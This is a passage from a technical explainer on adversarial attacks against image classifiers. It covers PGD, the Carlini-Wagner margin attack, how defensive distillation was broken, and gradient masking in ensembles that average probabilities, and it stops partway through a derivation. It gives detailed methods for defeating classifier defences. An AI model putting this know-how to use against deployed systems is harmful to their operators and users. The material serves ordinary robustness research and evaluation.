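# Gradient masking in ensembles that average class probabilities

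## Ensembles, logits and gradient attacks

An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of several models, called members, into one prediction. In image classification, the members are usually neural networks, and a common rule is to average the probabilities they give to each class. Such ensembles are often more accurate than a single member. They also tend to hold up well under adversarial attack, in which someone changes an image very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Some of that resistance is real, but some comes from gradient masking, where images that fool the ensemble exist but the gradient, the attacker's main search tool, does not lead to them. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a classifier gets from an image to a label and how an attacker works backwards through the same computation.

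### From image to label

To a classifier, an image $x$ is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The last layer of the network produces one number for each of the $K$ possible classes. These numbers, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

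$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Softmax converts logits into probabilities that are all positive and sum to one. It keeps the order of the classes, so it doesn't change the label that a single network predicts. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

Training also needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

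A network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might give a photograph of a cat the logits 3, 1 and −1. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 23.17, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The loss is $-\log 0.867 = 0.14$. If a small change to the photograph moves the logits to 1, 2 and −1, the probability of cat drops to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35, and the network classifies the photograph as a dog.

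### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an altered input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ but that the classifier gets wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. The perturbation bound ε is the most the attacker may change any pixel, so $|x'_k - x_k| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel $k$. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255, or about 0.031. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white, experimenters often allow 0.3.

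The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) specifies a white-box setting in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers it draws at test time, but not their values. Against an ensemble, a white-box attacker has every member and knows the rule that combines them. An attacker may still not use this knowledge. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) calls an attacker who runs existing methods without regard to the defence static, and one who fits the attack to the defence adaptive. A transfer attack needs less access, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another.

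Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier $F$ still labels correctly when the attacker does their worst. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\left[F(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. For networks of realistic size nobody can search every allowed $\delta$, so experimenters put a particular attack in place of the minimum. The number they get is therefore an upper bound: a better attack can lower it and none can raise it. For a sense of scale, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists at 8/255. Under the leaderboard's standard attack they average 53.4% robust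 accuracy. The most robust of them reaches 75.28%, and 93.6% on unaltered images.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks rest on the same idea as training, turned around. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the reference method. One step of it is

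$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

and the whole attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it gives the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel up or down by the step size α accordingly.
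4. Project, which is the operation $\Pi$: clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, often with several fresh random starts.

For example, a pixel with original value 0.500 can range from 0.469 to 0.531 under a bound of 8/255. If the random start puts the pixel at 0.520 and the gradient is positive for two steps in a row, steps of size 2/255 move it to 0.528 and then to 0.536, and the projection returns it to 0.531.

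The sign step follows the direction of steepest ascent when the bound applies to each pixel separately. It ignores the size of the gradient, so a gradient of one billionth moves a pixel exactly as far as a gradient of ten, provided that its sign is right. If the computer has rounded the gradient to zero, however, the pixel doesn't move.

Two older attacks are simpler versions of this. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. The basic iterative method takes several small steps but starts from the original image. By contrast, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and it measures progress using the logits instead of the cross-entropy.

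A failed PGD attack is informative only if PGD is a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues took a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from single networks, trained either normally or on adversarial examples, and it does not automatically carry over to a classifier with a different final stage.

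### Three ways to combine members

Write $z^{(m)}$ and $p^{(m)}$ for the logits and probabilities of member $m$ out of $M$. Probability averaging applies softmax inside each member and then takes the mean:

$$\bar p_i(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_i^{(m)}(x)$$

An ensemble that returns this average is a probability-output ensemble. Logit averaging takes the mean first, and applies a single softmax afterwards if anyone needs probabilities:

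$$\bar z_i(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_i^{(m)}(x)$$

Majority voting keeps only each member's label and picks the most frequent one:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_i \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j z_j^{(m)}(x) = i\right]$$

The rules can give different results for the same image. Suppose two members give the cat photograph the original logits of 3, 1 and −1, but an attack has thoroughly fooled a third.

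| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, members 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | cat |
| Logits, member 3 | −4 | 6 | 0 | dog |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.578 | 0.411 | 0.011 | cat |
| Average of the logits | 0.67 | 2.67 | −0.67 | dog |
| Votes | 2 | 1 | 0 | cat |

Softmax limits how much one member can contribute, because its probability for any class cannot exceed one, however extreme its logits. Summing logits removes that limit, so one member can outweigh the others. Devvrit and colleagues summed the logits of three differently trained networks and attacked the sum. On the resulting images, two of the networks were still right about two thirds of the time, but the third was right less than half the time and often pushed the sum to the wrong class. Voting avoids that problem, but a count of labels has no usable gradient, which makes the ensemble harder to test.

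An attacker can combine the ensemble's members differently from the defender. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared attacks that merge several models' logits, probabilities or losses, and found that merging logits worked best.

### Why ensembles looked promising

To change a vote among three members, an attacker has to fool two of them with the same image. If different networks have different weak spots, such an image should be harder to find than one that fools a single network, and for some photographs there may be none within the bound. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) based their defence on the observation that an attack which misleads one model often fails against others. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a geometric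 version of this argument, in which more diversity among the members shrinks the region of perturbations that work against most of them.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a formal version for majority votes whose members fail independently or with only weak correlation. If a perturbation fools each member independently with probability 0.3, it fools a vote of three 21.6% of the time and a vote of eleven about 8% of the time. When the probability is above one half, voting increases the failure rate, so a vote of three whose members each fail with probability 0.6 fails 65% of the time. But a white-box attacker breaks the independence assumption by looking at all the members and choosing a perturbation that makes them fail together.

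In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions around an image and that two models share a significant fraction of it, though they also found settings without transfer. Measured transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. Dong and colleagues ran a plain iterative attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The resulting images fooled that network every time, but fooled the related Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, raised the rate for Inception v4 to 48.8%. A low transfer rate under one attack is therefore weak evidence that another attack will also transfer poorly.

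How the members were built and trained also matters. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many distinct altered images an attacker needs so that most models in a pool are fooled by at least one. On MNIST, the attacker needed clearly more images against pools that mixed architectures than against pools whose members differed only in their random starting weights. Retraining twenty of the mixed models on labels from one shared teacher lowered the number again, although each model on its own was about as easy to fool as before.

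An early direct test gave evidence against the argument. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks that differed in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% under a one-step attack on all its members and still 87.9% when the attack targeted just one. He et al. similarly found that adaptive attacks could beat combinations of weak defences, mostly methods for detecting adversarial inputs, with little more distortion than they needed to beat the strongest component.

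Some papers still evaluate ensembles without attacking the members jointly. *CEAR* (2026), an ensemble defence, reports that attacks on one of its networks at a time succeed 46% of the time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, compared with 96.56% for a rival method. The rival is a single network attacked directly, so the comparison is between a transfer attack and a white-box attack. It gives little indication of how well the defence would withstand a joint attack on all its members.

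### When an attack fails

If PGD leaves an ensemble with 70% robust accuracy, that number alone is not enough to determine why the attack failed on those images. They may have no adversarial examples within the bound, they may have many that the gradient does not lead to, or the attacker may have run PGD badly.

A model is robust only if it withstands every allowed perturbation. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss stays small over the whole allowed set, then by definition no adversarial example exists there. PGD visits only a few points of that set, so its failure to find an adversarial example can never establish that the loss is small everywhere. Athalye and colleagues note that the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since a single successful attack refutes the defence.

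Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the defence's gradients don't point towards them. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which applies it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. An extreme example is any undefended network modified to return only its label, as a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays at its random starting point and measured robust accuracy rises sharply. But the network labels every image exactly as it did before, so every adversarial example still works.

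Less contrived cases of gradient masking show up when adversarial examples from another model succeed more often than a direct attack. The same 2016 paper includes an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples with a bound of 0.15. A one-step attack at ε = 0.3 using the network's own gradients succeeded 10.1% of the time. Examples computed on a substitute, a second network trained to imitate the first, succeeded 38.5% of the time, so masking accounted for at least 28 percentage points of the apparent robustness. When the training bound was 0.3, the two success rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. These rates are consistent with real robustness, but one-step attacks alone cannot confirm it.

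Athalye and colleagues reserve the name "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable. An attacker can mostly ignore this distinction, which is about how the masking arose. Athalye and colleagues found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, and broke six of the seven completely.

An attack can fail because it is badly run, even when the gradients are sound. Too few steps, a poor step size, a single random start or a loss that does not track misclassification can each cause this. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used well-known tools to break thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive. Badly run attacks are not sharply distinct from gradient masking. If PGD fails with the cross-entropy loss but succeeds with another, one can blame the defence for flattening the first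 loss or the attacker for choosing it.

The results of Strauss and colleagues show how hard the diagnosis can be. They combined ten CIFAR-10 networks by averaging their probabilities, then ran an eight-step iterative attack at ε = 0.02. Accuracy fell to 52.3% when the attack used one member's gradient, but only to 68.3% when it used the average of all ten members' gradients, which should have been the stronger attack. At least 15.9 points of the higher figure were therefore not robustness. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the members' gradients point towards different maxima and block one another. But the step size was 0.0025, so a pixel could reach the bound only if all eight steps moved it in the same direction. The attack also averaged the gradients of ten separate losses instead of using the gradient of the ensemble's own output.

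Averaging probabilities is another possible cause of gradient masking. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which proposes ensembles of adversarially trained networks, raises the concern that the softmax inside each member could saturate, meaning that its outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that they barely respond to changes in the logits. The gradient at the pixels would then be very small, however vulnerable the members were.

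## Why the Carlini-Wagner attack uses logits (2016–2017)

A saturated softmax had already made defensive distillation, a defence for single networks, look stronger than it was. The defence seemed to stop nearly every attack when it appeared in 2015, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it the next year. The attack they developed to do so became a standard test for other defences. It uses logits to measure its progress because they had found that probabilities often measured it poorly.

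### Defensive distillation

Distillation means training one network on the output probabilities of another, usually to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a version of softmax with an extra constant, the temperature $T$:

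$$p_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and −1 gets probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $T = 1$, but 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327 at $T = 100$.

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run this network over the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
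3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, still at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

Soft labels were meant to give the second network extra information. A badly written 7 might be labeled "60% seven, 40% one", which should keep the network from becoming overconfident and make its output change more smoothly around each image. Papernot and colleagues also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. They expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

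Their test attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), makes large changes to a few pixels, here at most 112 input values. They aimed it at every wrong class for 100 images per dataset. With $T = 100$, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The gradients almost disappeared, with a mean size below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother classifier and did not see how an attacker could exploit knowing about the defence. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST at ε = 0.3, from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

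### What the temperature did to the logits

The argument about sensitivity is flawed because training doesn't leave the logits fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network whose logits are divided by $T$ during training can learn to make them about $T$ times larger. At deployment the logits are no longer divided, so the softmax receives very large inputs. They found that the sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

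Suppose a network trained at $T = 100$ gives the cat photograph logits of 300, 100 and −100. At that temperature, the probabilities are the familiar 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $T = 1$, the probability of dog is about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, and both it and its gradient round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Now suppose a small change to the photograph moves the logits to 100, 200 and −100. The network labels the result a dog, again with extreme confidence. The temperature doesn't affect which images fool this network, but lowering it to 1 removes the gradient an attacker would use to find them.

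JSMA can also run on logits instead of probabilities, but that version failed for a different reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, even though moving one from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities. Counting such changes may lead the attack to reject a useful pixel, and larger logits make the problem worse. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax, take gradients of the resulting probabilities, and pick pixels with a slightly different score. The modified attack reached its chosen target class for 96.4% of images on the network distilled at $T = 100$, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had chosen the modifications to suit distilled networks, so the difference doesn't mean that distillation made the network weaker.

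### The full attack

Dividing by the temperature works only if the attacker knows why the softmax has saturated. The attack in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is more general. Instead of working within a fixed bound as PGD does, it looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network choose a target class $t$. Since the condition "the label is $t$" has no useful gradient, Carlini and Wagner replaced it with an objective $f$ that should be zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They then minimised a weighted sum:

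$$\min_{\delta} \; D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $D$ measures the distortion and the constant $c > 0$ sets how much the attack cares about misclassification relative to distortion. In the best-known version, $D$ is the sum of the squared pixel changes. Papers usually report its square root, the L2 distance, and the distortions below are L2 distances unless the text says otherwise. The objective is the margin loss:

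$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

This is the gap between the target's logit and the largest of the others. For the original cat photograph, with logits 3, 1 and −1 and dog as the target, $f = 3 - 1 = 2$. If the attack moves the logits to 1, 2 and −1, the gap becomes −1. With the confidence parameter κ at zero, the outer maximum returns 0, so making the dog logit larger gains nothing more. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes, the optimiser then only reduces the distance to the original image. With κ = 5, the attack would keep widening dog's lead until it reached 5. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point. An untargeted version uses the true class's logit minus the largest other logit.

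Distillation also doesn't stop the attack, because the attack uses the margin. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the margin by 100, but a value of $c$ that is 100 times smaller cancels this out, and the attack already searches for $c$. The procedure for one image is as follows.

1. Replace each pixel by $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimise over $w$, which can take any value. The pixel then always stays between 0 and 1, so the attack doesn't need to clip it.
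2. For a given $c$, run gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Carlini and Wagner allowed 10,000 steps in their comparison of objectives.
3. Adjust $c$ by binary search, 20 rounds in that comparison, to find the smallest value for which the attack succeeds.
4. Repeat from random starting points no further from the original image than the best adversarial example so far.
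5. Round the pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file. If rounding spoils the result, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

On MNIST, the margin objective rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations than necessary. For 70% of images, the smallest $c$ that worked gave a distortion within 5% of the best achieved with any $c$, and for 98% of images it was within 30%.

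Two variants use other measures of distortion. One runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until only a small set of pixels still changes. The other limits the largest change to any pixel, which is the quantity that ε bounds. Putting this maximum directly into the formula worked badly because its gradient affects only the most altered pixel, so Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold that they kept lowering.

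### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner chose logits after comparing seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST cases, using the same search for $c$ each time. The table gives the results with the tanh substitution. "Random target" means they drew the target class at random, and "hardest target" means they tried every wrong class and kept the most difficult one.

| Objective | Computed from | Success, random target | Mean distortion, random target | Success, hardest target |
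|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | probabilities | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Margin | probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% |
| Smoothed margin | probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% |
| Target's shortfall from 0.5 | probabilities | 55% | 4.03 | 24% |
| Logarithm of target's probability | probabilities | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Margin | logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed margin | logits | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

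The two plain margins give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the softmax is applied first. The attack always worked with logits, but with probabilities it failed on more than half of the random targets and on 82% of the hardest ones. The lower mean distortion of 3.22 is misleading because it covers only the successful attacks, which were presumably the easier cases. These were ordinary networks, so using probabilities can make an attack fail even when the model has no defense.

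Carlini and Wagner explain the failures by following a straight line from the original image to an adversarial example. Along that line, the target class's logit rises roughly linearly with distance (the correlation was above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10), so the class's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

This makes it impossible to choose a good $c$. Near the start, moving a small distance $h$ adds $h$ to the distortion and lowers $c \cdot f$ by about $c\,|\nabla f|\,h$. The step is worthwhile only if

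$$c > \frac{1}{|\nabla f(x)|}$$

For a probability-based objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image, so $c$ has to be around a million. When they searched for the best constant for the shortfall objective, the average was $10^6$. At the nearest adversarial example, however, the gradient had grown to $2^{-1}$. With $c$ still at a million, the pull towards misclassification is then about 500,000 times stronger than the pull towards a small perturbation. The optimiser moves in whatever direction lowers $f$ fastest and ends up with a poor solution. With a smaller $c$, it would never have left the original image. A logit margin has a fairly constant slope along the whole path, so one value of $c$ can balance the two terms throughout.

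The argument doesn't cover everything computed from probabilities. The logarithm of the target's probability did almost as well as the logit margins, and there is a simple reason for this. The gradient of $p_t$ contains a factor of $p_t$, which is tiny at the original image, but differentiating $\log p_t$ divides by $p_t$ and cancels it:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_{j} p_j \nabla z_j$$

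If the network is nearly certain of the true class $y$, the gradient of $\log p_t$ is close to $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_y$, the gradient of a logit margin. The factor $p_t$ cancels unless the computer has already rounded it to zero. The gradient of $\log p_y$, however, does vanish as $p_y$ approaches one. This difference makes the cross-entropy result hard to interpret. Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to a vanishing gradient, which fits a loss on the true class but not a loss on the target, and their printed formula has the wrong sign for a targeted attack. They also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, although it always succeeded and three others often failed.

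The imbalance is a problem for attacks that trade distortion against misclassification, which PGD doesn't do.

### What was left of distillation

All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image tested against networks distilled at $T = 100$, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random targets, distillation raised the mean L2 distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This understates the CIFAR-10 increase, which is over 80%, but the perturbations remained very small. On CIFAR-10, the version that limits the largest pixel change needed a change of 0.023 on average, up from 0.013 but still below the usual bound of 8/255 (about 0.031).

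A second experiment tested the effect of the temperature $T$. Papernot and colleagues had found that JSMA's success fell steadily as $T$ rose, and Carlini and Wagner saw the same when they reran it. Under their own L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and mean distortion was −0.05. Dividing the logits by $T$ should have made the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, but the method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why.

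Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network and tried the resulting images on a distilled one. Images that barely fooled the first network often failed on the second. Raising κ made them transfer more often, and at κ = 40 nearly all of them did. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. They recommended this test as a routine check for new defences because it works even when a defence blocks gradients completely.

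The SecML-Torch software library's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* reproduces the apparent robustness of defensive distillation and its failure on three MNIST images. PGD with 200 steps at ε = 0.3 leaves a distilled network's accuracy at 100%. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to a difference of logits, reduces accuracy to 0%. Adversarial examples computed on the network that supplied the soft labels also reduce it to 0%. Three images are enough to show the mechanism but too few to estimate the attacks' success rate.

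Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, writing that attackers could now evade the original defence and naming gradient masking as a cause. Their new variant kept the temperature at 1 throughout and added an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, transferred attacks did about as well against the variant as direct ones, which is consistent with sound gradients. However, an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work could still get past it at some settings.

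### Attacks on combined defences

Distillation was a single defence. He and colleagues tested three combinations of defences with versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, each adapted to its target.

The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colour levels uses rounding, which has no useful gradient, so the attack took gradients from the original image and the smoothed copy, then checked each candidate image against the full detector. It succeeded on every image. On MNIST, the mean distortion was 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone and 1.38 for no defence. On CIFAR-10, the full detector needed a mean distortion of 0.601, less than the 0.945 for colour reduction alone.

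The second combination put three separate detectors in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm. Here the attackers built a single vector of logits for the whole system. They kept the classifier's $K$ logits and added one for a new class, "adversarial":

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \left(1 + \max_j d_j(x)\right)\max_{i \le K} z_i(x)$$

where $d_j(x)$ is positive when detector $j$ raises an alarm. As long as the classifier's largest logit is positive, the new class wins exactly when some detector objects. An ordinary targeted attack on any other class therefore has to fool the classifier and all three detectors together. The distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors also had overlapping blind spots. Examples built to evade one of them evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

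The third combination is the closest to the ensembles in later work because it averages its members' probabilities. Abbasi and Gagné (2017) had noticed in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* that adversarial images from one class tend to be misclassified into a few other classes. For each class, they found the labels that accounted for at least 80% of these confusions, then trained one specialist on that subset and another on the remaining classes. With ten classes, this gives twenty specialists, plus a generalist trained on all ten.

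Every class belongs to ten of the specialists' subsets, so it can get at most eleven votes. If some class gets all eleven, the ensemble averages the probabilities of those eleven members. Otherwise it averages all twenty-one. In that case each class has at most ten of the twenty-one votes, so if every member is nearly certain of its own answer, no class can average much above 0.48. This fits Abbasi and Gagné's finding that most misclassified adversarial images had a confidence below 0.5, which let the system reject them. But they had computed all those images on a separate network, and nobody had yet attacked the ensemble itself.

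He and colleagues did so by adding up a logit-based penalty $J$ over the generalist and every specialist that knows the target class:

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j \,:\, t \in U_j} J\left(z^{(j)}(x'), t\right)$$

where $U_j$ is the set of classes that member $j$ can recognise. The attack takes the logits inside each member, which avoids the question of what to use as logits for averaged probabilities. If it fools all eleven relevant members, the voting rule itself discards the other ten. He and colleagues accepted an adversarial image only if the ensemble's confidence in the wrong class exceeded its average confidence on unaltered images, 0.9997.

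They tested only MNIST, because the published CIFAR-10 networks were too inaccurate to be confident even on unaltered images. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion of 3.87. Fooling a single network at its own normal confidence took a mean distortion of 3.65, so the twenty specialists increased the distortion needed by about 6%. The true benefit may be smaller, since the single network's confidence threshold was slightly lower. An earlier preprint by He and colleagues put the increase at 81.2%, but it described the ensemble as taking a majority vote and didn't apply these confidence thresholds.

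*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) reported that white-box attacks succeeded considerably less often on an ensemble of specialists than on a single network or an ordinary ensemble. This is compatible with the earlier result from He and colleagues, because a success rate depends on the attack and how much distortion is allowed. They set no limit on distortion and measured how much the attack needed.

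## What averaging probabilities does to logits and gradients

He and colleagues attacked the ensemble of specialists through the logits inside each member. They had to, because the output of a probability-output ensemble doesn't come from a single softmax, so there is no single logit vector to put into the margin loss. For one network the problem doesn't arise, even if the network returns only probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

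$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The second term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare two classes:

$$\log p_y - \log p_i = z_y - z_i$$

The cat photograph has probabilities of 0.867 for cat and 0.117 for dog. Their logarithms differ by 2, as do the logits 3 and 1. An attacker can therefore compute the margin loss from a single network's probabilities, unless the computer has rounded them to 0 or 1.

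### Why the average has no such logits

The averaged probability is a sum of $M$ fractions with different denominators, so its logarithm doesn't split into one term per member. Applying softmax to $\log \bar p_1, \dots, \log \bar p_K$ returns $\bar p$, so these numbers are logits in that sense, but they are neither the members' logits nor an average of them.

This is easiest to see with two classes, the true one and one other. Each member is then fully described by its lead $d_m$, which is its logit for the true class minus its logit for the other class. Its probability for the true class is

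$$p_m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d_m}}$$

and the member is right when its lead is positive. Three members with leads of 3, 3 and 3 give an averaged probability of 0.953. Leads of 9, 0 and 0 have the same mean but give 0.667.

*Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging logits picks the same class as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. A member that gives a class almost no probability greatly lowers that class's score in a product, but adds almost nothing to it in a sum.

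Averaging also hides how certain the remaining members are once one has been fooled. Suppose one member of three assigns the true class a probability close to zero. The average can then be at most about 2/3, and $\log \bar p_y - \log \bar p_o$, where $o$ is the other class, can be at most about $\log 2 = 0.693$. This difference is almost the same whether the two remaining members have logit leads of 20 or 200. An attacker who treats it as a margin will think that the image is close to the decision boundary, even though another member must still lose its entire lead before the ensemble's prediction changes.

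### The gradient, member by member

The gradient of the ensemble's cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log \bar p_y$, shows how much each member influences an attack. The factor $1/M$ becomes a constant under the logarithm and drops out, leaving

$$\nabla L = -\frac{\sum_m \nabla p_y^{(m)}}{\sum_k p_y^{(k)}}$$

Let $L_m = -\log p_y^{(m)}$ be the loss of member $m$ on its own. Then $\nabla p_y^{(m)} = -p_y^{(m)} \nabla L_m$, and substituting this gives

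$$\nabla L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} s_m \nabla L_m, \qquad s_m = \frac{p_y^{(m)}}{\sum_k p_y^{(k)}}$$

The ensemble's gradient is thus a weighted sum of the members' gradients. Each weight $s_m$ is member $m$'s share of the total probability that the members assign to the true class, so the weights add up to one.

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) derived the same weights while studying how to train an ensemble as a single model. Training and attacking share this calculation as far as the logits, after which training propagates the derivative to the model's parameters and an attack propagates it to the pixels. The paper's main text nevertheless claims that all members receive identical gradients whether one averages logits or probabilities. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) points out that this holds only for logits, and derives the exact gradients for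 three losses. They are as follows, where $\bar q$ is the softmax of the averaged logits.

| Loss | Derivative with respect to member $m$'s logit for class $i$ |
|---|---|
| Mean of the members' own losses | $\frac{1}{M}\left(p_i^{(m)} - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\right)$ |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities | $s_m\left(p_i^{(m)} - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\right)$ |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged logits | $\frac{1}{M}\left(\bar q_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\right)$ |

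The 2015 paper found that ensembles trained on averaged probabilities ended with nearly twice the loss of those trained on averaged logits, and attributed this to unstable gradients. The 2023 paper found that both kinds of joint training did badly, by similar amounts, and attributed this to a harder optimisation problem. So the training results are not good evidence that averaged probabilities are hard to attack, and the formula itself is more informative.

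With two classes, the loss falls as a member's lead rises, at a rate of

$$s_m(1-p_m) = \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{\sum_k p_k}$$

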